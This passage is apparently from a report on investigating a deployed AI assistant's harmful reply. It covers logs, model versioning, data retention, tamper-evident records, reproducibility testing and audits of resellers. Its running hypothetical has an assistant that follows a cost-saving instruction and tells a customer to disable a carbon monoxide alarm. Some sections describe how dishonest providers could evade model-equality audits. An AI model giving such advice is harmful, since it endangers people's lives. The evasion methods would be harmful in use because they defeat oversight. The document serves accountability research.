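| Time and request number | 7:42 p.m. on October 14, with the number the API assigned | Time only | Yes | Yes |
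| Model requested | The model name in the boiler company's code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model that answered | The requested snapshot, or a substitute | No | If the API reports it | Yes |
| Instructions | That day's prompt, with the rule about gas and the line about call-outs, plus any text the developer added | No | Its own text | All of it |
| Conversation | The message about the alarm and everything before it | Yes | Yes | Until deletion |
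| Retrieved documents | The article on worn-out alarms, as it then read | No | Yes | The passages sent to the model |
| Tool calls | The stock check for a new alarm, with query and result | No | Yes | Whatever passed through the API |
| Settings | Sampling settings, length limit, reasoning effort | No | Those it chose | Yes |
| Filter decisions | Each filter's version and what it decided | No | Its own filters | Its own filters |
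| Reply | The text the model produced and the text on the screen | Text on the screen | Both | Text the model produced |
| People | Who last edited the prompt, the article and the filters | No | Its own staff | Its own staff |

Many logs record each event without enough detail to reconstruct it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but not the query or the data returned. In the boiler case, the entry "searched help pages, 7:42 p.m." would have the same problem, because it doesn't show whether the assistant ever saw the article about alarms.

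They also prove that if checking a rule requires a certain field, and no relevant entry contains it, nobody can determine from the log whether the system followed the rule, however many entries there are. The boiler company's rule was to send every question about gas to the emergency line. If its log doesn't record whether the assistant classed a message as a gas question, nobody can tell from the log whether the assistant recognised the danger and ignored the rule or never recognised the danger.

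### What a model name pins down

The boiler company's log will probably contain a model name. How much that name proves depends on the developer's naming rules.

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to one fixed snapshot. Some older models also have an alias, a name that points to the latest dated snapshot of that version. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, and claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a fixed ID. IDs since the 4.6 generation are also fixed, although they look like aliases because they carry no date. Anthropic gives every new version a new ID. A customer can look up which snapshot an alias currently points to through the API, as Anthropic's *Get a Model* describes. The result is good evidence about an old reply only if the customer looked it up at the time and saved it.

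OpenAI also sells access to dated snapshots, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and to names that it can point at different snapshots over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that it pointed chat-latest at a new snapshot four times between June 24 and November 24, 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for commercial products, so a boiler company that used chat-latest would be partly responsible for the uncertainty. *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for OpenAI's flagship model, says that snapshots let a customer "lock in a specific version", but in September it listed only the undated name gpt-6-astra as a snapshot. A customer could not tell from that list whether OpenAI would ever change the weights behind that name.

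Parts of the system around a model's weights can change while the model ID stays the same. Anthropic promises not to update the "weights or configuration" of an existing ID, but says that the request router, the safety classifiers (small models that act as filters) and the sampling logic can all change. It is evidently using "configuration" more narrowly than usual. It tells customers who notice a change in behaviour under a stable ID that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

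So the boiler company can pin down the model ID, its own prompt, its help pages, its tools and whichever settings the developer lets it choose, but not the developer's filters or routing. Some models also now offer fewer settings. GPT-6 Astra does not accept custom values for temperature or top_p, the two usual sampling settings. It also does not report the probabilities of the words it generates, which would have helped an investigator see how close the model came to giving the right advice.

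Developers also retire snapshots. OpenAI scheduled gpt-5-2025-08-07 for shutdown on December 11, 2026, about sixteen months after the date in its name. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal compliance requires a shorter period. Yet its schedule allows only three months for the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027. Some customers may be able to buy continued access to a retired model, but a lawsuit can easily continue after the model involved has been shut down. An investigator who wants to rerun the customer's message should do so before the shutdown date and keep the results.

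### Changes nobody can see from outside

Suppose the boiler company runs the same fifty gas questions every Monday. One week the assistant sends 41 of them to the emergency line, and the next week 48, although the company has changed nothing. The developer may have altered a filter or the routing, or the difference may be chance. Even if the developer announces an update, the boiler company doesn't know why seven more questions went to the emergency line, or what else the assistant now does differently.

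The philosopher Joshua Hatherley calls this problem "update opacity", meaning that users cannot understand how or why an update changed a system's reasoning or behaviour. It differs from the familiar complaint that nobody can see inside a model. People can still learn from experience when to trust an opaque system, but an update can make that experience misleading without warning. For a claimant, a test in November is therefore weak evidence about a reply in October, even if the model name is the same.

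OpenAI made a change of this kind in September 2026. It released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22 and three days later fixed a bug that had degraded their understanding of images. A boiler customer who uploaded a photo of her alarm on September 24 was using a worse system than one who did so on September 26, but the model name in the log would be the same for both. OpenAI announced the fix and advised customers who use images to rerun their tests. That is about as open as a developer can reasonably be in a public notice, but each customer still had to find out how the bug had affected its own product.

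A claimant needs a dated list of changes, including changes to filters, and results from the same tests run before and after each change. Freezing every system would be a poor alternative, since the frozen version would have kept the bug.

Anthropic initially gave customers no such notice about a safeguard in its Claude Fable 5 model. According to WinBuzzer (2026), the safeguard altered the model's responses to suspected distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. After researchers objected, Anthropic apologized in June 2026 and said that it would visibly route such requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. A customer who had logged every request before the apology would have had the right model name for the altered replies but no sign that they had been altered.

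Visible substitution is much better for an investigator, provided that someone records it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that its classifiers can decline a request, which the customer's software can then send to another Claude model. Anthropic's own app switches models automatically by default and labels the reply with the model that wrote it. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect, the testing tool published by the British government's AI Security Institute, records which model produced each output. The boiler company's log should do the same, because the model the company requested may not be the one that produced the reply.

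### How long the evidence lasts

The developer may have far less to hand over than the customer's lawyer expects. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect someone from harm. These logs may include prompts, responses and classifier results. OpenAI's main API for new products also stores responses for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, which keeps the content of their requests out of the abuse logs and overrides any instruction to store responses, with some exceptions.

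Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company does not keep the content of API conversations by default, except for those with its Fable and Mythos models, which it must keep for 30 days. The company may keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated safety systems have flagged it.

Under these rules, the boiler conversation would be among the first deleted, because a safety system built to catch misuse would probably not flag a polite question about an alarm and a polite answer. An obviously suspicious conversation might be kept until 2028. If the customer spends five weeks in hospital before she calls a lawyer, the boiler company may hold the only full copy. This reverses the usual imbalance, because the developer can identify the snapshot but may no longer have a record of what anyone said to it.

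Keeping data longer reduces privacy, and the two developers have responded to this differently. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it needs the 30 days to detect attacks that "span multiple requests", though it expected customers to dislike the rule. OpenAI was previewing a way to monitor for danger without keeping the data. Both companies were thinking about attackers, and neither arrangement aims to preserve evidence for people harmed by the model's advice.

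The deployer therefore needs its own log and cannot rely on the developer's storage. OpenAI deletes business customers' compliance logs after 30 days, so a company that wants them for longer has to download them regularly. OpenAI also scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to close on November 30, 2026, and told customers to move the prompts into their own code. A boiler company that stored its prompts only there and missed the notice could lose the best evidence of the instructions it gave the model.

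### Revealing later changes to a record

If the boiler company does keep its own log, the developer can object that the company could have edited it after the accident. The same objection applies to the developer's log. Cryptography can partly address this problem.

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash, while a file with one comma changed gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A tamper-evident log uses hashes as follows:

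1. The boiler company writes the first entry, containing its prompt, and computes the hash of that entry.
2. It writes the second entry, containing the customer's message, and computes a hash of this entry together with the previous hash. Every later entry continues in the same way. In symbols, hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁), where eₙ is the new entry and H the hash function.
3. It signs the latest hash with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that hash.
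4. It sends the signed hash to somebody outside, such as its insurer.

Suppose that in December an employee deletes the line about call-outs from the first entry. The hash of that entry no longer matches the hash included in the second entry, so anyone who recomputes the chain detects the change. The employee could recompute every later hash to hide the deletion, but the last hash would then differ from the insurer's copy. The outside copy is essential because a company that holds both the log and the signing key could otherwise rebuild the entire log and sign it again.

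Nian and colleagues rank records on four levels: no protection, append-only (entries cannot be deleted or reordered), hash-chained, and signed. Only two of the approaches they surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. Added delay is a weak excuse for leaving records unprotected. They report on Aegis, a program that checks an agent's tool calls before they run and writes a signed, hash-chained record of each. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while the model itself typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond.

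But these measures protect a record only after someone seals it. If the boiler company's software writes the wrong model name into an entry, the hash preserves the wrong name. If an employee edits the prompt before the software makes the entry, the chain is still valid. Numbered entries help detect a later deletion, but not a conversation that nobody logged, such as one held through a second, unlogged route to the model.

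Two independent logs are a better check on truth and completeness. If the boiler company and the developer each record the hash of every request and give their lists to an outsider, the outsider can compare the lists to find requests missing from one of them. This works only for events both companies can see. Only the developer could record a change to its internal filter, so comparing the logs would not reveal that the change had been left out.

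### Tang's proposal for models

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, has proposed applying similar methods to the models themselves. In *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, Tang (2026) objects that no outsider can confirm that the system described in a system card is the one people are using, or that the published transcripts are complete. Makers of closed operating systems do better, in Tang's view, because they can publish a hash for each component, which lets anyone check whether two copies match. Tang proposes three steps.

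The developer would first publish an identity hash for each deployed snapshot as part of the model ID. This would commit the developer to a specific file instead of just a name. However, outsiders without access to the weights cannot compute the hash themselves, so at this stage they could not tell if a dishonest developer published one hash and served another model.

The usefulness of a hash also depends on what it covers. A hash of the weights alone would have missed the boiler company's prompt and every filter. Anthropic already promises fixed weights and warns that behaviour can change anyway, so such a hash would mainly let outsiders check that promise, although changes to the weights are not the main source of trouble. A single hash of the whole configuration would change with every small adjustment to a filter, and customers would learn only that something was different. A list of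 separate hashes for the weights, the developer's prompt, each filter and the serving software would be far more useful, and would fit Tang's comparison with operating systems. Even then, the customer would know which part had changed but not how the change affected the assistant's advice.

Tang wants outsiders to be able to replay the snapshot under deterministic inference, where the same input always gives the same output. This takes more than setting the randomness to zero. Du and Chen (2026) found in *Audita* that processing several requests at once can change the order of the arithmetic, which changes the rounding, so they ran their exact replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server. A commercial service that handles thousands of customers together is unlikely to work that way. A replay could show what the snapshot does under controlled conditions, but it might not reproduce the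 exact sentence the customer received.

The next step would be to record the tests for the system card inside secure hardware, with complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs, and an attestation, which is the hardware's signed statement about which software and model it ran. If the tests behind the earlier claim that a model gave safe advice in 98 of 100 conversations were recorded this way, the developer could not replace a bad transcript or substitute a safer snapshot undetected. It could still run the hundred conversations five times elsewhere and record only its best attempt, unless it had to register each run in advance. It could also choose easy questions without invalidating the attestation.

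Finally, a third party would hold a copy of the deployed model in escrow and release it on a schedule fixed in advance. Tang gives the example of releasing it once public models already dominate on all the risks being tracked. People could then compute the hash themselves and check the transcripts. The planned release makes the published hash credible, because a developer that lied about it would expect somebody to find out. Escrow would also preserve a snapshot after the developer had retired it.

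The customer in the boiler case might have to wait years, though, and people could argue for just as long about whether public models had caught up on every risk. Escrow would serve her better if a court-appointed expert could use the stored copy earlier, under confidentiality, and if that copy included the developer's filters as well as the weights. Escrow would also give thieves another copy to target. Tang suggests improving the scheme with zero-knowledge proofs, which could show that a committed model produced a particular output without revealing the weights, but doesn't estimate how much computation they would need for a large model. The post briefly outlines the scheme and doesn't test it. The hash, the recording and the escrow are each fairly weak without the other two.

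### Agents that hand work to other agents

The boiler assistant wrote its own reply. Suppose instead that it had passed the message to a second agent that sells spare parts, and that this agent had recommended removing the battery and ordering a new alarm. The boiler company's log would list the parts agent. But the serious mistake may have been sending a carbon monoxide warning to a sales agent.

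Nian and colleagues describe this gap in current records. In their example, one agent delegates a task to another, which uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's call but not who began the task or how the system picked the add-on. Aegis has the same weakness. Its signed records identify the agent that acted and the session it acted in, but not the full chain of delegation behind the action. Stronger signatures would not fix this, because the records lack the fields for that information.

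If the log is lost, investigators can sometimes recover part of the chain from the text, but only if identifying signals were built into the text when it was generated. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides statistical signals in each agent's choice of words, which an auditor with the right key can read later. It attributed about 82% to 87% of tokens, the word fragments that models write in, to the correct agent. With all agent identifiers removed, agent-level attribution was only about 21% to 24%, although the comparison methods reached at most 4%. Auditors can use the signals to work out which agent wrote a passage and in what order the passages were written, but not who told the agent to write it.

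Du and Chen's system, Audita, is designed to record the chain as it forms. Every agent signs each message it sends, lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and states the effect it intends. Audita stores the messages in a sealed log, and all parties to a dispute hold the same hash of that log. After an accident, Audita discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, then looks for the smallest set of remaining commands whose removal would have prevented the accident. It checks the result by rerunning the events without those commands.

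It then grades each cause with the formula ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|), where |X| is the number of commands in that smallest set and |W| is the number of other facts that the calculation has to hold fixed at what actually happened. If removing one command would have been enough to prevent the harm, its grade is 1. Suppose the line about call-outs and the article about worn-out alarms would each have produced the bad advice alone. Removing either one changes nothing, so a test that removes only one at a time would identify neither as a cause. Audita has to remove both together, so |X| is 2 and each gets a grade of ½. If the advice had needed both, each would get a grade of 1. The grades are therefore not shares of the blame and need not add up to one.

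In Audita, an agent can be found culpable only if it caused harm and its own signed messages show that it broke a duty registered in advance. Du and Chen prove that malicious agents with valid keys can arrange events so that an agent that kept to its duties becomes a real cause of the harm, but they cannot get it declared culpable. Any such arrangement also leaves evidence of who made it. Du and Chen also prove that deleting evidence cannot get a culprit certified as innocent, and that the deletion leaves a gap in the record that identifies who wrote the missing messages.

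They also prove that no standard such an auditor applies can be both sound and complete. A sound standard clears everyone who followed their duties, and a complete one catches everyone whose wrong output caused the harm. An agent can follow every duty and still cause harm through an honest mistake, so a standard that was both would have to clear and catch the same agent. Catching every mistake requires knowing the right answer independently, and the record does not contain it. Audita would clear a boiler assistant that followed every rule its owners registered even if its advice was lethal, which could happen simply because the rules were bad.

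The choice of duties often changes the verdict. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. A developer that wrote the duties for its own model could therefore strongly influence the verdict.

In the main experiment, groups of language models solved school mathematics problems, and the researchers deliberately introduced faults. The version of Audita without access to the correct answers had an average responsibility error of 0.159, against 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. Part of this advantage comes from the test's design, because the researchers defined true responsibility using the same theory of causes and duties that Audita applies. The test on accidents with no culprit is more persuasive. Audita blamed nobody in all 300 cases, while the language-model judges named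 somebody every time, even though their instructions allowed the answer "none".

The guarantees also assume that investigators can rerun the system exactly, that agents influence each other only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key. All the models in the experiments had public weights. With a closed model, investigators can only repeat the request many times and estimate how much removing a command lowers the risk. The second assumption is the harder one to meet in the boiler case, because the developer's router and filters influence the reply without sending the boiler company a signed message. Even a perfectly sealed log of everything the company could see might therefore not contain the cause.

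## Reproducing the behaviour through the public interface

The boiler company's records may not show why its assistant told a customer to take the battery out of her carbon monoxide alarm. But the assistant is still running, so anyone can send it the same message again. If it repeats the bad advice, the first reply was not a one-off. A safe reply is weaker evidence against a recurring fault than it seems, because the failure may be rare or the service may have changed since October.

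A single repeat is weak evidence either way, so testers need to measure how often the behaviour occurs. The customer's lawyer can test this only through the chat box on the boiler company's website. The boiler company can send requests directly to the developer's API with its own prompt and help pages, which it can change at will. An expert working for the customer would need an API account and those documents, and might need a court order to get the documents.

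### Running the test

A careful tester would work in this order:

1. Fix the conditions. The tester writes down the model ID, the prompt and help pages as they stood on October 14, the tools, the settings and the customer's whole conversation. Every run starts a new conversation, so that one reply can't influence the next. The tester also records which model the API reports for each reply.
2. Define a failure and choose the number of runs before starting. A failure here could be any reply that suggests silencing the alarm without first telling the customer to get out and call the emergency line. A tester who stops at the first bad reply can report "one failure in twelve runs" for a system that fails once in two hundred.
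3. Score blind. The people who grade the replies shouldn't know which configuration produced them. Two people should grade each reply separately and report how often they disagreed.
4. Report the rate with an interval, and account for every run, including errors and refusals. In the earlier example, testers saw 30 failures in 1,000 runs. That is a rate of 3%, with a 95% interval from about 2.1% to 4.3%.
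5. Change one part at a time, and alternate the versions. If the tester runs the original prompt in the morning and the shortened one in the afternoon, a change to the developer's service at noon will look like an effect of the prompt.

No outsider can fix the developer's filters and routing, so "the same conditions" means the same as far as the tester could make them.

### Why the same question gets different answers

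A language model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. The temperature setting controls how often the software draws a token other than the most likely one. The assistant might begin with "Please leave the house" in 70 runs out of 100 and with "That sounds like" in the other 30, and the rest of each reply depends on its opening words.

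Identical requests often get different replies even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely token and the replies should therefore match. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, describes an experiment in which the company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model with public weights 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

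The cause is rounding, as Du and Chen also found. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. The differences inside a model are usually far smaller, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one the model outputs.

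Thinking Machines found that the order changes mainly because the server processes requests in groups of varying size. It handles many customers' requests at once, and the software divides up the arithmetic differently for large and small groups. Many engineers attribute the changing order to parallel processors finishing at unpredictable times, but the same group of requests, processed together, gives the same result every time. The boiler customer's reply can therefore depend on how busy the service was at 7:42 p.m., although no other customer's text has leaked into hers.

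When the company rewrote the operations so that their order no longer depended on the size of the group, all 1,000 replies were identical. But the rewritten operations were slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the improved deterministic version. These results are encouraging for Tang's proposal that outsiders should be able to replay a snapshot exactly, because the server would not have to be kept free of other work and handle one request at a time, as Du and Chen's did. The developer would still have to install the software and pay for the slower service. It would also have to keep the same hardware, since *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors can change replies too. The problem is worst in reasoning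 models, which write out long working before they answer, because an early rounding difference can change all the reasoning that follows.

In the boiler case, therefore, neither side should expect to recover the exact reply the customer received. A developer that replays her message once at temperature zero and gets good advice has shown only what its system did once, under that day's load. The tester should also spread the runs over different days and hours.

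### How many runs are enough

If runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs on average, a tester who does 100 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05. This means n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 runs.

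The same formula gives the highest failure rate compatible with a test with no failures. For 100 runs, at 95% confidence, this rate is the p for which (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, or about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick approximation for any such test.

| Runs | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 failure | Highest rate a clean result leaves open (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 3.0% |
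| 500 | 61% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% |

Failure rates this low matter because a product may answer many people. If the boiler company's assistant handles 50,000 questions about alarms in a winter and fails once in 1,000, about fifty households get the dangerous advice. A 100-run test of the same system would usually find no failures.

API fees are seldom a good reason for doing too few runs. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the September price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If each run sent 2,000 tokens of prompt and help pages and got back 300, then 3,000 runs would cost about $21, plus the cost of any reasoning tokens. Paying two people to read the 3,000 replies would cost much more.

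The arithmetic fails if the runs are not independent. A router that keeps sending one tester to the same server, or software that returns a stored reply to a repeated question, can make 1,000 runs little more informative than one. Varying the wording helps avoid stored replies. It also broadens the test, because a thousand copies of the customer's message measure the danger of that message, while a hundred different messages about alarms, sent ten times each, give a better idea of how the assistant treats alarms in general. The ten replies to each message will tend to resemble each other, though, so a tester who treats all 1,000 as independent will compute too narrow an interval.

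### With and without the deployer's prompt

To find out whether the bad advice comes from the model or from the boiler company's prompt, a tester can send the customer's message 500 times with the prompt and 500 times without it, keeping the help pages and everything else the same. The results below are invented.

Suppose the assistant fails 38 times without the prompt and 40 times with it. The rates are 7.6% and 8.0%, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2.9 to +3.7 percentage points, so the prompt may make no difference. The assistant also fails without the boiler company's instructions, which points to the developer's service. An outsider can't isolate the model itself, because they can't remove the developer's own hidden prompt or its filters. The help pages also remain in both versions, so the tester would have to repeat the runs without them to rule them out.

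Suppose the assistant fails once without the prompt and 40 times with it. The difference is 7.8 percentage points, with an interval from about 5.4 to 10.2, so chance is a very poor explanation. The cause lies in the boiler company's configuration or in how the model responds to it.

More runs can separate those two. The tester could restore the prompt and remove the article on worn-out alarms. If the failures drop from 40 to 3, the prompt does little harm alone, and the bad advice mostly depends on having both documents. The tester could then put the article back and delete only the instruction to reduce engineer call-outs. If the failures drop to 5, that instruction causes most of them. Finally, the tester could send the full prompt and article to another developer's model. Two failures in 500 would suggest that the first model is unusually likely to put a sales instruction ahead of a danger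 sign. Forty-five would suggest that the boiler company had written a configuration that many models would handle badly.

None of these counts is enough to show who is at fault. Where the counts are 38 and 40 failures, the model has a dangerous tendency, but the developer may have told its customers not to use it for safety questions. The boiler company could also have found the problem easily, because at a failure rate of 8%, trying the message 50 times before launch would have given it about a 98% chance of seeing at least one bad reply.

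In the case of 1 and 40, the boiler company wrote the text that triggers the failure, an instruction to save on call-outs. But that is an ordinary instruction for a repair firm, and the developer sells its model to businesses that write such text every day. If the developer's own tests had shown that cost-saving instructions weaken the model's safety warnings, the developer knew of a danger that the boiler company had little reason to suspect. The counts can show where a change would have prevented the harm, but who should have made that change is a legal question.

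### Checking that two endpoints serve the same model

All these tests depend on the tester reaching the same model as the customer. The boiler company might have bought its access from a reseller, which passes requests on to the developer or claims to. In that case, the company has to compare two endpoints, the addresses to which software sends requests.

Asking a model what it is does not reliably identify it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could often name their family and maker, but success rates were below 5% for questions about their size or numerical precision. A system prompt telling a model that it was Meta's LLaMA often changed its answer. Comparing replies word for word is also unreliable. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries at temperature zero to commercial services and to their own copies of two public models, and the outputs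 never matched exactly.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole distributions of replies. Their method sends the same prompts many times to both endpoints, then checks whether replies from different endpoints resemble each other as much as replies from the same endpoint do. They measure the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which both have the same token or character. The statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

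MMD = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

If two replies match at 12 positions on average, whether both come from endpoint A, both from endpoint B or one from each, the MMD is zero. If the average for replies from different endpoints falls to 9, the MMD is 6. To find out whether 6 is more than chance would produce, the tester can pool all the replies, split them at random into two groups, compute the MMD again and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give an MMD of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the endpoints differ.

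In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test detected the typical alteration about three times in four (median power 77.4%). The alterations included quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save money, and watermarking, which biases the choice of words to make the text recognisable later. The test also usually detected brief fine-tuning, even on computer code unrelated to the test prompts.

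Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that nine companies were running in the summer of 2024 to serve four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven produced different output distributions from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that its co-author Liang co-founded Together AI and that no provider saw the results before publication.

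An endpoint can deviate without being worse. On a coding test, the MMD between two endpoints correlated only moderately with the difference in their accuracy. For the boiler company, a failed equality test would mean that results from one endpoint may not apply to the other, and the company would still have to run its gas questions on both.

The Llama audit was possible because Meta's published weights gave Gao and colleagues an independent standard. A closed model has no public weights, but a tester can still compare a reseller with the developer's own API, or that API today with replies saved from it last month. Outsiders can't use this test to check whether the developer's API serves the model described in the system card, because the only available standard comes from the developer. If the developer had quantized the model everywhere the day after its safety tests, the reseller and the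 official API would still match.

A dishonest provider can also defeat the test. When Cai and colleagues mixed replies from a full-precision Llama model with 20% from a quantized copy, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest service by chance. A provider could also recognise auditors' usual questions and send only those to the genuine model. Honest providers can fail the test too, since different serving software sometimes shifts the distribution of replies from the same weights. Cai and colleagues thought the most robust solution was secure hardware that attests to the model it runs, though this needs the provider's cooperation.

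Work in 2026 has concentrated on resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models (2026)* examined "shadow APIs" that claim to sell access to well-known models. For part of the study, the researchers applied Gao and colleagues' test to eight model configurations from three of these services. The models that one service sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed detectably from the official versions on both a mathematics test and a science test. The researchers warn that passing Gao and colleagues' test would not have proved a service faithful, because it covers only the samples they collected. *KBF (2026)*, whose probes test the limits of what a model knows, took its reference replies from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. The KBF researchers sensibly fixed the provider and switched off substitutes, but their reference replies still depend on OpenRouter's reliability.

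Miao and colleagues use much simpler questions and the official API as the reference for closed models. They ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, since models have stable and rather odd preferences even when someone asks them to choose at random. The audit has five such questions, with 50 replies to each, and compares the results with 1,000 stored replies per question from the reference. A chi-squared test, which measures how far two sets of counts differ, gives a p-value for each question. The method then combines the p-values as follows:

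T = (1/5) × Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)], and the combined p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

The formula keeps uninformative questions from hiding the result of an informative one. If four of the five questions give no evidence of a difference, with p-values of 0.5, each adds zero to the sum. If the fifth has a p-value of 0.001, T is about 64 and the combined p-value is about 0.005, which is strong evidence of a difference. A plain average of the five p-values would be about 0.4.

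The researchers tested this on 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, substituting each model for each of the others. For the four models they examined most closely, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. In simulations, it could also identify the substitute from a list of candidates and estimate the share of requests the substitute had handled.

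The audit reacts to much more than a change of model, though. GPT-6 Sol failed every time when the researchers kept the model the same but gave it a persona, a long neutral text to read first or an instruction to prefer certain options. Some changes that the researchers classed as minor (neutral system prompts, small adjustments to the sampling settings and shorter limits on replies) also caused frequent failures for three of the four models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was steadier and passed at least 69% of the time under each minor change. A boiler company that compared its finished assistant with the bare official API would probably get an alarm caused by its own prompt. To avoid this, it has to send the same prompt to both endpoints. If they still differ, the cause could be another model, a hidden instruction or an added tool, and the test can't distinguish between these.

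### When the service changes over time

In the earlier example of fifty weekly gas questions, the number that the assistant sent to the emergency line rose from 41 to 48. If nothing had changed, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in twenty. A company that makes this comparison every week should expect two or three false alarms a year, and it will miss most small changes. Repeating the questions after an alarm takes little effort and is usually enough to distinguish a real change from chance.

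More sensitive monitoring is possible when a service reports log probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly request a single token and average the log probabilities the API reports for it. These numbers also vary from run to run, but their average is stable enough to reveal a single step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of existing methods. However, the developer decides whether to report the probabilities. Anthropic's API did not report them in March 2025, when Cai and colleagues surveyed the main services, and GPT-6 Astra does not either. Developers could make silent changes easier to detect, at little expense, by reporting the probability of one token.

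Detecting a change in a model's behaviour is easier than interpreting it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and many readers took the results as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. For example, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as the model had sent them fell steeply. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of capability. The newer version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted correct programs with those marks as failures.

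The objection is right about capability, but it gives a developer limited help in a dispute. A customer whose software fed code generated by GPT-4 directly into another program had a broken product in June, regardless of how capable the model still was. The changed behaviour supports the boiler company's claim if it says that an update damaged its assistant, but to show that the new model has lost the ability to deal with carbon monoxide, the company needs tests that would reveal that ability if the model still had it.

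A service can also deteriorate without the developer intending any change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's replies between August and early September of that year. InfoQ (2025) gives the details. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31. A misconfiguration corrupted output from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for four days in late August and from Sonnet 4 until September 2. A fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the hardware, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The symptoms and their frequency differed across hardware platforms, so users' reports didn't point to a single cause.

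Some users might have suspected that Anthropic was saving money at busy times. The developer and blogger Simon Willison, in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, quotes the company's denial that it ever reduces quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load". Outsiders have no good way to check the denial, though the detail of the published account makes it more believable. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed inside the company for too long. The users who complained had noticed real problems that Anthropic's monitoring missed, which is a reason to treat a cluster of complaints as evidence even when each one is only an anecdote.

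Faults like these can make an honest attempt at reproduction fail. Suppose the boiler assistant had been running on an affected model, and had given dangerous advice in 0.5% of replies from healthy servers and 20% of replies from faulty ones. With 16% of requests going to faulty servers, the overall rate would have been about 3.6%. A tester who sent the message 200 times during that hour would have expected about seven failures. After the repair, the same tester would have expected one, and might well have seen none. The model name would not have changed, and the developer could truthfully say that its model rarely gives such advice.

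The claimant would then need the developer's incident records to connect the reply with the fault. The first public notice may be incomplete. Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of affected models in its incident log for these bugs, *Model output quality* (2025), on September 12, minutes before it announced that it had deployed mitigations for every problem.

### When the tested model is not the released one

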